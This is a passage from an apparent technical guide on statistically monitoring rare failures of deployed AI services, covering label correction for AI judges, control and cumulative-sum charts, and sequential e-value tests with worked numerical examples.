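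Neither version helps with the one-in-a-million failure. With human labels alone, a random sample of 100,000 conversations gives a standard error of 3.2 per million. The original method raises it to about 100 per million, because about 100 false flags in the sample add noise that the detector's few correct flags cannot offset. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ close to zero. But for rare failures, ρ² is roughly the sensitivity times the precision, here 0.9 × 0.0009, so even the best λ reduces the variance by less than 0.1%. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the formulas for the number of human labels needed likewise reduce to the classical ones when the predictions carry no information. For such failures, the operator gains far more by using the scores to decide which conversations people read, as in the stratified sample.

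### Correcting the labels of AI judges

Much of the recent work on these methods is about AI judges that compare or grade other models' answers. It deals with common outcomes, where corrections are most likely to work.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. They then tested both on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With human labels for only 10% of about 400 to 500 comparisons, the Rogan-Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on average, which made them nearly useless because a win rate must lie between 0 and 1. The intervals from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, were 0.27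 to 0.30 wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. For some combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains valid when the true rate differs between the human-labelled data and the new data. In their simulations of such a difference, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased. This matters for monitoring because the true rate may change. An operator using prediction-powered inference needs fresh human labels from current traffic, since the detector's average error depends on how common failures are. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, collect new labels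 in every monitoring period.

Reusing old error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula takes less work, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on new material. Fiedler found that this assumption failed on biology exam questions. The difference s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 when one judge graded answers from Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one model's error rates to both can make the better model appear, with high confidence, to be the worse one. An operator who changes the AI system therefore has to check the detector's error rates again.

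Lee and colleagues also asked when correcting a judge with human labels works better than estimating the rate from those labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. Under their formula, a judge that is right 99% of the time on both failures and harmless conversations beats human labels alone only if the failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. In general, the lower limit is close to the judge's error rate, so for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, the judge could make only about one error per million.

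### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

All these methods treat human labels as correct, but reviewers make mistakes too. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviews with the majority view of three reviewers, using policy experts' labels as the reference. The majority's false-positive rate was 1.9 percentage points lower in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% and 1.3% of acceptable items in those areas.

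On the hypothetical service, a much smaller error would spoil the estimate. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 0.1% of the false flags, they would add 100 false failures a day to the 90 real ones. In a random audit of ten million conversations, the same error rate would produce 10,000 false failures alongside ten real ones. Having a second person check every confirmed failure takes little work, because there are few, and it catches careless mistakes, but not cases where both people misread an ambiguous rule the same way.

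Even experts disagree. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If every response had a right answer and each clinician erred independently and equally often in both directions, each would have been wrong 13% to 18% of the time. These were difficult cases, so the figures do not apply to ordinary traffic.

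There may also be no single correct failure rate, because people can disagree about what counts as a failure. Suppose everyone agrees that 100 conversations a day are failures, while another 300 are failures only under a strict reading of the policy. The rate is then 1 or 4 per million, depending on the reading, and collecting a larger sample would not show which is correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. Such a procedure makes the estimate repeatable, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. An operator can at least publish the rate under both readings.

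Replacing human labels with an AI judge's labels hides the judge's errors. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) uses expert-validated AI labels as the reference for a cheaper measure based on risk scores. Any error left in the AI labels carries over to the cheaper measure, so comparing the two cannot reveal it.

A constant bias distorts estimates of change less than a shifting one does. Dobi and colleagues found that, in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics caused more short-term variation than sampling error did, so labelling more items would not have made the trend more reliable. When one of their alarms goes off, they relabel the same items and send the ones that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting that the rate has changed.

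## Control charts and cumulative-sum charts for failure counts

A Shewhart control chart compares each day's failure count on its own with a limit, usually three standard deviations above the baseline mean, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds it. Suppose reviewers confirm an average of 4 failures of one rare kind per day. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is 2, so the limit is 10 and the alarm is raised at 11 or more failures in a day.

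If the rate stays at 4 failures a day, the count exceeds the limit about once in 350 days. If the rate doubles to 8, each day has an 18% chance of exceeding the limit, and the alarm comes after about 5 days on average. A rise to 6 is much harder to catch because the daily chance is only 4%. The average wait is then about 23 days, during which about 47 extra failures occur.

These averages are called *average run lengths*. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) defines the average run length as the mean number of plotted points until the first alarm. An operator wants the average run length to be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. Individual runs vary a lot around the average. If a false alarm occurs every 350 days on average, there is a 10% chance of one in the first 37 days.

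Run length is measured in data points. For normally distributed data, limits set three standard deviations either side of the mean give about 370 points between false alarms. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) applies these limits to temperatures in a production process that yields 30 points an hour, so 370 points cover about 12 hours. An operator who switches from daily to hourly counts therefore has to choose the limit again.

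### Failures too rare to count by the day

If a failure happens once every ten days on average, the mean is 0.1 a day and the limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 1.05. The chart therefore raises an alarm on any day with two or more failures, which gives a false alarm about every 214 days. Because counts are whole numbers, the next lower limit would raise an alarm for every single failure, and the next higher one would give a false alarm about every 18 years.

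The chart also discards most of the evidence. If the failure rate doubles, the average wait for an alarm is 57 days. About 11 failures occur in that time instead of the usual 6, but the chart raises an alarm only when two fall on the same day.

Plotting the time between failures avoids dividing time into days, nearly all of which have no failures. If failures follow a Poisson process, the gaps have an exponential distribution, here with a mean of 10 days. But a single gap is weak evidence. An alarm whenever two failures come within 12 hours of each other has about the same false-alarm rate as the daily chart and detects a doubling of the failure rate in 52 days, which is hardly better than the daily chart.

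Timing several failures together works much better. Five failures take 50 days on average. If the operator times each successive group of five and raises an alarm when a group takes less than 33 days, false alarms come about every 211 days, and the chart detects a doubling of the failure rate in 32 days on average instead of 57.

Only about 1% of gaps last more than 46 days, so a longer gap is a reason to check that the detector still works. The daily chart can't provide this warning because its normal reading is zero.

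### Page's cumulative sum

A run of slightly high days can be strong evidence even if no single day is remarkable. In 1954 E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which carries the excess over from one day to the next:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total S, which starts at 0. Each day, the chart adds that day's failure count x(t) to S and subtracts a reference value k, setting S to 0 if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

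The value of k follows from the likelihood ratio. Let μ₀ be the old rate and μ₁ the increased rate that the operator wants to detect. Under the Poisson formula, the probability of a count x at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate is

(μ₁/μ₀)^x · e^(−(μ₁ − μ₀))

because x! cancels. The logarithm of this ratio is x · ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀). Dividing by ln(μ₁/μ₀), which doesn't depend on the day, leaves x − k, where

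k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀)

Adding up x − k is therefore equivalent to multiplying daily likelihood ratios, but on a more convenient scale. A daily count favours the new rate over the old one only when it exceeds k. The sum has a floor at zero because the change could begin on any day. Without the floor, months of normal counts would build up a large negative sum that a real increase would first have to cancel.

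For a rise from 4 to 6 failures a day, k is 2/ln(1.5) = 4.93. Rounding it to 5 keeps S a whole number. Here are ten days of made-up counts with k = 5 and h = 9:

| Day | Count | Count minus 5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | +3 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | +4 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | +2 | 11 |

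On day 9, S equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it, so the alarm comes on day 10. The Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm, since no count is above 10. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, estimates the start of the change as the day after S was last zero, which in the table is day 6.

### Choosing the threshold

The operator sets h based on how often false alarms may occur. One way to find h is to simulate many long streams of Poisson counts with a mean of 4, average the time to the first alarm, and raise h if that time is too short. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) describes the same search with resampled past data, so the operator doesn't need to assume a distribution.

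For this chart an exact calculation is also possible. Before an alarm, S can only be one of the whole numbers from 0 to 9, and tomorrow's value depends only on today's value and tomorrow's count. Such a process is a *Markov chain*. From S = 0, a count of 5 or less leaves S at 0 (a probability of 79%), a count of 6 moves it to 1 (10%), and so on. If L(i) is the expected number of days until an alarm starting from S = i, and q(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j in a day, then

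L(i) = 1 + Σ q(i, j) · L(j)

where the sum runs over the ten values of j. These are ten equations in ten unknowns, and solving them gives L(0) ≈ 420 days. With other values of k, S can take too many values for this. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) uses a method that Brook and Evans published in 1972, which splits the range from 0 to h into equal intervals and treats each as a single state at its midpoint.

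Bourazas points out that whole-number counts limit the choice of run lengths. The average time between false alarms would be about 270 days with h = 8 and about 650 days with h = 10.

Solving the same equations for higher rates shows what the cumulative sum gains:

| True rate per day | Shewhart chart, alarm above 10 | Cumulative sum, k = 5 and h = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | 352 days | 420 days |
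| 6 | 23 days | 10 days |
| 8 | 5.4 days | 4 days |
| 16 | 1.1 days | 1.4 days |

The cumulative sum detects the rise to 6 in less than half the time the Shewhart chart takes, with slightly fewer false alarms. For a fourfold jump, the Shewhart chart is a little faster. Bourazas explains that the Shewhart chart is a cumulative sum with h = 0 and k equal to the limit. By the formula for k, a limit of 10 best suits a jump from 4 to about 20 failures a day, so the chart is slow to detect a rise to 6. Many practitioners run both charts, although the two together give more false alarms than either alone.

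Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a given change faster than the cumulative sum tuned to that change. The proof assumes the correct likelihood ratio, and a wrong one can delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses cumulative sums within a single answer to find where a language model starts making things up. A version that assumed a normal distribution, which fit the data poorly, took 41 tokens (pieces of words) to raise an alarm, longer than the 31 taken by a simple detector that judged each token separately. A version that learned the statistic from data took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught.

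A cumulative-sum chart can also track the gaps between failures. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares it with a Shewhart chart on records of escalator faults and repairs. By the 16th observation, the cumulative sum was high enough for an alarm even with a limit that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart missed the change even with a limit that allows one in 50. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) describes a continuous-time version for medical outcomes that can rise only when a failure occurs, so it needs no counting period.

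### The weighted average as an alternative

The exponentially weighted moving average, which Roberts introduced in 1959, also remembers past counts. The operator updates an average Z every day:

Z(t) = w · x(t) + (1 − w) · Z(t − 1)

With w = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and a count from ten days ago about 2%. Setting w to 1 gives the Shewhart chart. The long-run standard deviation of Z is the standard deviation of a single count times √(w/(2 − w)). Here that is 2 × 1/3 = 0.67, so a limit three standard deviations above the baseline of 4 is 6. If Z starts at 4, the ten counts in the table bring it to 5.98 on day 9 and 6.18 on day 10, so this chart raises its alarm on the same day as the cumulative sum.

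Z is easier to explain than S because it estimates the current failure rate. Its disadvantage is that it has no floor. After a fortnight with few failures, Z may have fallen to 3, and a real increase then has to raise it by 3 instead of 2 to trigger the alarm. A smaller w makes the chart more sensitive to small, lasting changes and slower to show large ones, much like a smaller k.

### Charting raw flags

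Confirming failures takes work, so an operator may chart flags instead of confirmed failures. On the hypothetical service, with 100 failures a day, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about 1,090 flags a day, 90 of them correct. The standard deviation of the daily flag count is 33.

If failures double, the detector produces 90 more flags a day. It also produces 90 more if failures stay the same but the false-positive rate rises by 9%, from 1 in 100,000 to 1.09 in 100,000. Either change raises the average to 1,180 flags a day. A Shewhart chart with a limit of 1,189 would then raise an alarm within two or three days on average, but the chart would not show whether the cause was a serious fault or a slightly worse detector. If failures double while the false-positive rate falls by 9%, the average flag count does not change, so the chart hides both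 changes.

Reviewers can tell the two explanations apart by reading a random sample of 300 flags. They would normally confirm about 25 failures, compared with about 46 if failures had doubled and about 23 if the detector had drifted. At three minutes per flag, this takes 15 hours, so the operator can chart flags every day and have reviewers read a sample only after an alarm.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks the detector directly by having the AI judge rescore a fixed set of items at regular intervals. People label the items in advance and the labels stay the same, so if the scores move, the judge must have changed. When Li switched the judge from one version of a Gemini model to another, the method identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs. In a harder test, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also disturbed the main chart, and the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. A common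 alternative, repeating a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because it doesn't correct for continuous checking.

However, a fixed set can't reveal a false-positive rate that rises because the traffic has changed. When Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged conversations about the news, the classifier itself had not changed, so its scores on a fixed set would have stayed the same. Finding the problem would have required reading current flags.

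### When the baseline is not constant

Even a chart of confirmed failures is unreliable if the expected count changes for harmless reasons. Suppose the service averages 5 failures on each weekday and 1.5 on each weekend day, which is still 4 a day over the week. With a fixed limit of 10, false alarms come about every 100 days instead of every 350, nearly all of them on weekdays, and the chart would almost never detect even a doubling of the weekend rate. The operator can fix this by giving each day its own baseline. For the cumulative sum, k grows in proportion to the baseline, so to detect a 50% rise the operator subtracts about 6.2 from each weekday's count and 1.9 from each weekend day's.

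The expected number of failures also depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose 20% of the 100 million daily conversations are agent runs, which fail 3 times per million, and the rest are chats, which fail 0.5 times per million. The total is 60 + 40 = 100 failures a day. If agent runs grow to 30% of traffic, the total becomes 90 + 35 = 125, even though neither failure rate has changed. The operator can correct for this by calculating each day's expected count from that day's mix.

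Medicine has corrected for the difficulty of cases for decades. A chart that Steiner and colleagues published in 2000 adjusts for how ill each surgical patient was, so that difficult cases don't count against the surgeon. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) generalises that chart and recalculates the alarm threshold at every step. A computer simulates thousands of outcomes for the current cases, assuming nothing has changed, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen small share of the simulated sums exceed it. This keeps the false-alarm rate constant when the number or type of cases varies.

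Clustered failures need a different correction. When the 100 daily failures come in bursts of four, an alarm set at 125 goes off falsely about once every 10 days instead of once every 114. If the operator can recognise the bursts, for example because each comes from one user or one broken tool, they can count each burst once, and the counts will follow a Poisson distribution again. This chart doesn't show whether bursts are getting larger, so burst size needs a separate chart. If the operator can't recognise the bursts, they can estimate the variance from past counts and widen the limits.

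Dependence between days harms charts that accumulate evidence more than charts that judge each day separately. Bourazas gives the example of a cumulative sum designed to average 200 observations between false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations, the average falls to 38. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that if a chart judges each day separately and raises an alarm whenever a valid p-value is at most α, its average run length is at least (1 + 1/α)/2, whatever the dependence. With independent days it would be 1/α, so dependence can at worst roughly halve it. For the cumulative sum, Bourazas recommends predicting each observation from the preceding ones and charting the prediction errors, which are approximately independent.

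The baseline is an estimate, with a standard error of 0.37 after thirty days at 4 failures a day. If the true rate were 4.4, the Shewhart chart would raise a false alarm every 176 days instead of every 352, and the cumulative-sum chart roughly every 110 days instead of every 420. Halving the standard error takes a baseline period four times as long. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, build the uncertainty into the threshold and keep re-estimating the baseline from earlier data.

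Continually updating the baseline is also risky, because a slow rise in failures gradually becomes part of it. Franck and colleagues note that researchers who study changing data, and who call the cumulative sum the Page-Hinkley test, usually average all observations so far, including the current one. An operator worried about slow deterioration should keep a fixed baseline for comparison.

Labels arrive late, which makes the latest count look low and a rise in failures hard to see. If reviewers confirm 60% of a day's failures by the next morning and the rest over the following week, the operator can wait a week, which adds a week to every detection delay, or compare the early count with 60% of the baseline and use 60% of k. Counting failures by the date of the conversation rather than the date of the review prevents a false alarm when reviewers clear a backlog.

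### Tests on machine-learning models

Franck and colleagues used their chart to monitor *calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. They trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals, using 40,000 pictures with no planes or birds, and adjusted its probabilities until they were well calibrated. They then gave it 8,000 more pictures of the same kinds, followed by 2,000 of planes and birds. The chart raised no alarm during the first 8,000 pictures, then raised one after 47 pictures of planes and birds.

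This was an easy test, since every picture after the change was of a new kind and the chart received the correct answer for each one. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that detection would take longer if new kinds appeared only occasionally. They also ran four versions of the chart, each tuned to a different type of miscalibration, and only two detected the change. An operator who doesn't know how a model will go wrong therefore needs several charts, with a stricter threshold on each to keep false alarms down.

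Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, monitored an AI system that looks for cancer in mammograms. Each simulated day consisted of 100 examinations of women without cancer. After 60 days, a filter that removes noise from the images raised the system's specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times with different thresholds, measuring h and k in standard deviations of the daily figure:

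| h | k | Average detection delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |

Raising h from 4 to 5 lengthened the delay by one day and cut the false alarm rate by more than a factor of three. The last figure is shaky because it rests on about four false alarms, as 1,000 runs with 60 unchanged days each contain at most 60,000 days. The chart becomes very slow when k is too large for the change. In a separate simulation of a smaller change (0.6 standard deviations), raising k from 0.6 to 1 lengthened the average delay from 27 days to 184. Prathapan and colleagues also note that a hospital would first need a period of normal operation to establish the baseline.

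People sometimes act on a model's output and so change the outcomes on the chart. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians may arrange extra care for patients at high risk, and if that care prevents a return, the prediction looks wrong. The researchers compared six cumulative-sum procedures, which combined three criteria (average accuracy of the predictions, accuracy within subgroups, and overconfident predictions in any subgroup) with two sources of data (ordinary practice and randomised treatment).

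They simulated twelve kinds of deterioration and limited the chance of any false alarm to 10% over 4,000 time points. Checking for overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful of the three criteria. Randomising treatment helped only when the deterioration affected the treatment that clinicians used less often. A naive chart that ignored the clinicians' reactions detected the deterioration fastest when performance declined for all patients, but was among the slowest in some other settings. AI operators face a similar problem when a service starts blocking the answers its detector flags. Fewer failures then reach users, and a chart of completed failures falls even if the underlying model has become worse.

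Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used a cumulative sum to track how far the steps in each agent run departed from the predictions of a model of healthy runs. Each alarm flags a single run. The tests covered 2,823 runs, many with injected failures. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the monitor detected 48% to 100% of cases in which an agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which it received the wrong document. Its advantage over a simpler detector without memory was 9 percentage points when a run ended within three steps of the failure and 40 points when at least nine steps followed, because a cumulative sum needs time to build up.

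False alarms were the monitor's main weakness. In one comparison it caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%), while a fixed rule that recalculated each agent's stated total from its tools' results caught 60% of failures with no false flags. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents using one model and applied it to agents using another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and barely distinguished them from failed ones. Recalibrating it on the second model's healthy runs restored most of its accuracy.

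## Sequential tests for data checked continuously

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical service adds up all failures since the start of the year and tests every evening, at the ordinary 5% level, whether the rate differs from the baseline. If nothing has changed, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how the chance of at least one false alarm grows when someone repeats the test on accumulating data:

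| Tests so far | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

The figures assume normally distributed data, a good approximation for about 100 failures a day. Twenty tests on separate data would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower here because successive totals overlap, but it still rises towards 100% as the operator keeps testing.

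Scientists have the same problem. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance, but operators can't, because monitoring requires them to keep checking. Operators could instead use a stricter significance level for every test, but Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, expects this to be more cautious than necessary because it ignores the dependence between successive results.

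### Wald's test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every observation. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the failure rate is still 1 per million conversations or has doubled to 2. After k failures in n million conversations, the likelihood ratio of the doubled rate to the old one is

Λ = 2^k · e^(−n)

Each failure doubles the ratio, while the passing of each million conversations multiplies it by 0.37. Let α be the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing a doubling. Wald's test continues until Λ reaches one of two boundaries:

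- If Λ rises to (1 − β)/α, the operator concludes that the rate has doubled.
- If Λ falls to β/(1 − α), the operator concludes that it has not.

With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the boundaries are 900 and about 0.1. After 10 million conversations, the operator would conclude that the failure rate had doubled if there were 25 or more failures, and that it had not changed if there were 11 or fewer. With 12 to 24, the operator would keep counting.

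The test needs about 15 million conversations on average if the rate has doubled and 7.5 million if it has not. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 27 million. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The lower boundary is a problem for monitoring because a failure rate that is normal today may double tomorrow. The operator can remove it and keep only the upper boundary, but must then limit the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited time.

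### Betting against the baseline

Ramdas and colleagues explain such a limit with a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with $1 and stakes about a millionth of their money on each conversation. They lose the stake if the conversation contains no failure, and their money doubles if it contains one. The bet is fair at a failure rate of 1 per million, because a one-in-a-million chance of doubling their money balances the almost certain loss of a millionth of it. The gambler's money after any number of conversations equals Λ, the likelihood ratio in Wald's test.

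Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1,000. If this happened with a probability above 0.001, their expected money would exceed the $1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. This is *Ville's inequality*. If M is the gambler's money and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

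An operator who raises the alarm when M reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This holds even if the operator checks after every conversation, or keeps monitoring because the evidence looks promising.

An *e-process* is a quantity that is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at every possible stopping time. Ville's threshold of 1/α works for every e-process. The likelihood ratio is the simplest example. When both rates are known, it is also the e-process whose logarithm grows fastest on average after a change. Other e-processes can test a hypothesis that covers many possible rates, such as "at most 1.2 failures per million".

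### How long detection takes

After a change, the logarithm of M grows at a steady average rate, called the information per conversation. An alarm comes when the logarithm reaches ln(1/α), so the average detection delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / information per conversation

For counts that follow a Poisson distribution and rise from μ₀ to μ₁ per million conversations, the information per million is

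I = μ₁ · ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀)

For a doubling from 1 to 2 per million, I is 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.386. With α = 0.001, the average delay is 6.9/0.386, or about 18 million conversations, a little over four hours of traffic on the hypothetical service. Individual delays vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 11 million conversations.

A tenfold reduction in α adds only 6 million conversations, because the delay depends on its logarithm. The quality of the data matters much more, as these delays for the same doubling show. The last three rows assume a detector with 90% sensitivity:

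| What the operator counts | Rate per million before and after | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure | 1 → 2 | 18 million conversations |
| Failures confirmed by reviewers | 0.9 → 1.8 | 20 million |
| Raw flags, false-positive rate 1 in 100,000 | 10.9 → 11.8 | 190 million |
| Raw flags, false-positive rate 1 in 1,000 | 1,000.9 → 1,001.8 | 17 billion |

Missed failures add little to the delay here, while false flags lengthen it from hours to almost two days or, in the last row, nearly six months. Reviewers can avoid the two-day delay by reading all the flags in the third row, but at three minutes per flag, that takes about 55 hours of reviewing a day, even when nothing is wrong.

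### When the new rate is unknown

The gambler in the example bets that the rate has doubled. If the true rate rises to only 1.2 per million, that bet tends to lose money and will probably never trigger an alarm. Ramdas and colleagues describe the usual remedy, the *method of mixtures*, in which the gambler splits the starting money among bets on several possible rates. Each bet is fair under the null hypothesis, so the combined bet is also fair and the threshold stays at 1/α.

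With three equal parts, the total is always at least a third of what the best of the three would have earned with all the money. The mixture therefore adds at most about ln 3 to the logarithm that has to build up. The delays for α = 0.001, in millions of conversations, are approximately:

| True new rate per million | All money on the true rate | All money on 2 per million | Money split between 1.2, 1.5 and 2 |
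|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 370 | usually no alarm | at most 430 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 174 | at most 74 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | at most 21 |

If the failure rate doubles, the mixture delays detection by at most 3 million conversations, or about 45 minutes of traffic. That short delay is worth accepting because a test designed for a single rate may be designed for the wrong one.

The operator can also use betting to estimate the current failure rate. The operator runs a separate bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not yet reached 1/α. These rates form a *confidence sequence*, a range that is recalculated as data arrives. With probability at least 1 − α, the range contains the true rate every time it is calculated. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable on one day chosen in advance, but someone who recalculates it every day will eventually see it exclude the true rate.

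To stay valid under continuous checking, a confidence sequence has to be wider than an ordinary confidence interval. After one day with 100 failures, the ordinary interval runs from about 80 to 120 failures a day, while a 95% confidence sequence tuned for the first day runs from about 70 to 130. After 100 days with the same average, the ordinary interval runs from 98 to 102 and the confidence sequence from 96.4 to 103.6. The operator can raise an alarm when the lower end of the confidence sequence rises above the highest acceptable rate.

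### Two promises about false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. The average run length of a control chart is a weaker guarantee because it limits only how often false alarms occur. A chart that averages one false alarm a year will almost certainly raise one eventually.

A single bet has the stronger guarantee but works poorly for monitoring, because the gambler loses money while nothing is wrong. After 30 ordinary days of betting that the failure rate has doubled, the logarithm of the gambler's money is about −920. If the rate then doubles, the logarithm rises by 39 a day, so the gambler needs about 24 days just to recover the original dollar.

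*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet with each observation. An *e-detector* can be the total value of all the bets started so far. If nothing has changed, each bet has an expected value of at most $1, so the expected total when the operator stops is at most the expected number of bets started. If the alarm sounds only when the total reaches 1/α, the average number of bets started by then must be at least 1/α, and so the average run length is at least 1/α observations.

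The guaranteed average time between false alarms depends on how often the operator starts a new bet. If the operator starts one with every conversation and sets 1/α to 1,000, the guaranteed average is only 1,000 conversations, or less than a second of traffic. If the operator starts one every million conversations, guaranteeing an average of at least a year requires setting 1/α to 36,500. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate then takes at most about 28 million conversations on average, whenever the doubling happens.

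An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can give later bets less starting money, so that all the bets together never cost more than $1. A later bet must then grow more to trigger an alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest starting amounts that shrink only slightly faster than 1/s for the s-th bet. With these amounts and a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 40 million conversations if the change comes after one day, 59 million after a year, and 66 million after ten years.

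On a service this busy, the stronger guarantee requires less than eight extra hours after a year. For the rarer failure that occurs 4 times a day, it would require about an extra week.

The two promises also require different measures of delay. *Lorden's criterion* is the average delay after a change, given the worst possible time for the change and the worst possible data before it. For a cumulative-sum chart, the worst case is a change that occurs when the sum is at zero. The 1986 proof that no chart is faster uses this criterion. Pollak's criterion also uses the worst time for the change but averages over the earlier data, provided that no false alarm has occurred. Under the stronger promise, the worst-case average delay has no upper limit, because the delay grows slowly with the age of the monitor.

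A cumulative-sum chart is equivalent to keeping only the largest of the bets. The sum of the bets is never smaller than the largest, so an e-detector that adds them raises its alarm at least as early at the same threshold. The chart can be as fast only if the operator knows the baseline distribution well enough to calculate a lower threshold for it. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum for data without a reliable model. They demonstrate their framework on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. With the threshold set so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

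### When the baseline is wrong

These guarantees require the baseline to be correct for as long as monitoring runs, which may be years, and small errors can undo them. Suppose an operator takes the normal rate to be 1 per million, bets on a rise to 1.2 per million, and raises an alarm when the stake has grown 1,000-fold. If the normal rate is really 1.05, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is nearly 4% instead of 0.1%. If it is 1.1, the stake tends to grow over time even though the failure rate hasn't changed, and a false alarm is certain eventually.

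One solution is to test against a rate above the baseline. Heinrichs argues that an operator should do this anyway, to avoid alarms for changes too small to matter. If the operator tolerates any rate up to 1.2 per million and bets on a rate of 2, the guarantee holds for every rate up to 1.2. Detecting a rise to 2 then takes about 31 million conversations instead of 18 million.

Saha and Ramdas's method works without a known baseline rate. It tests every possible constant rate and raises an alarm only when the data contradicts all of them. The method has to learn the old rate from normal traffic, so their results on detection delay apply only to changes that come after a sufficiently long normal period. If the system has been failing at the same rate since the first day, there is no change to detect.

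False alarms also become more likely when failures are linked. If failures come in bursts of four, each burst multiplies the gambler's money by 16, although the overall rate is still 1 per million. The chance of ever reaching $1,000 by betting that the rate has doubled rises from at most 0.1% to about 14%. Xie expects dependence to be normal in AI traffic, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. Xie's paper contains no experiments. In it, Xie proposes testing each score against what the preceding interactions would predict, and suspending old guarantees after a real change until the operator has rebuilt them for the new conditions.

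### Monitoring a stream with few labels

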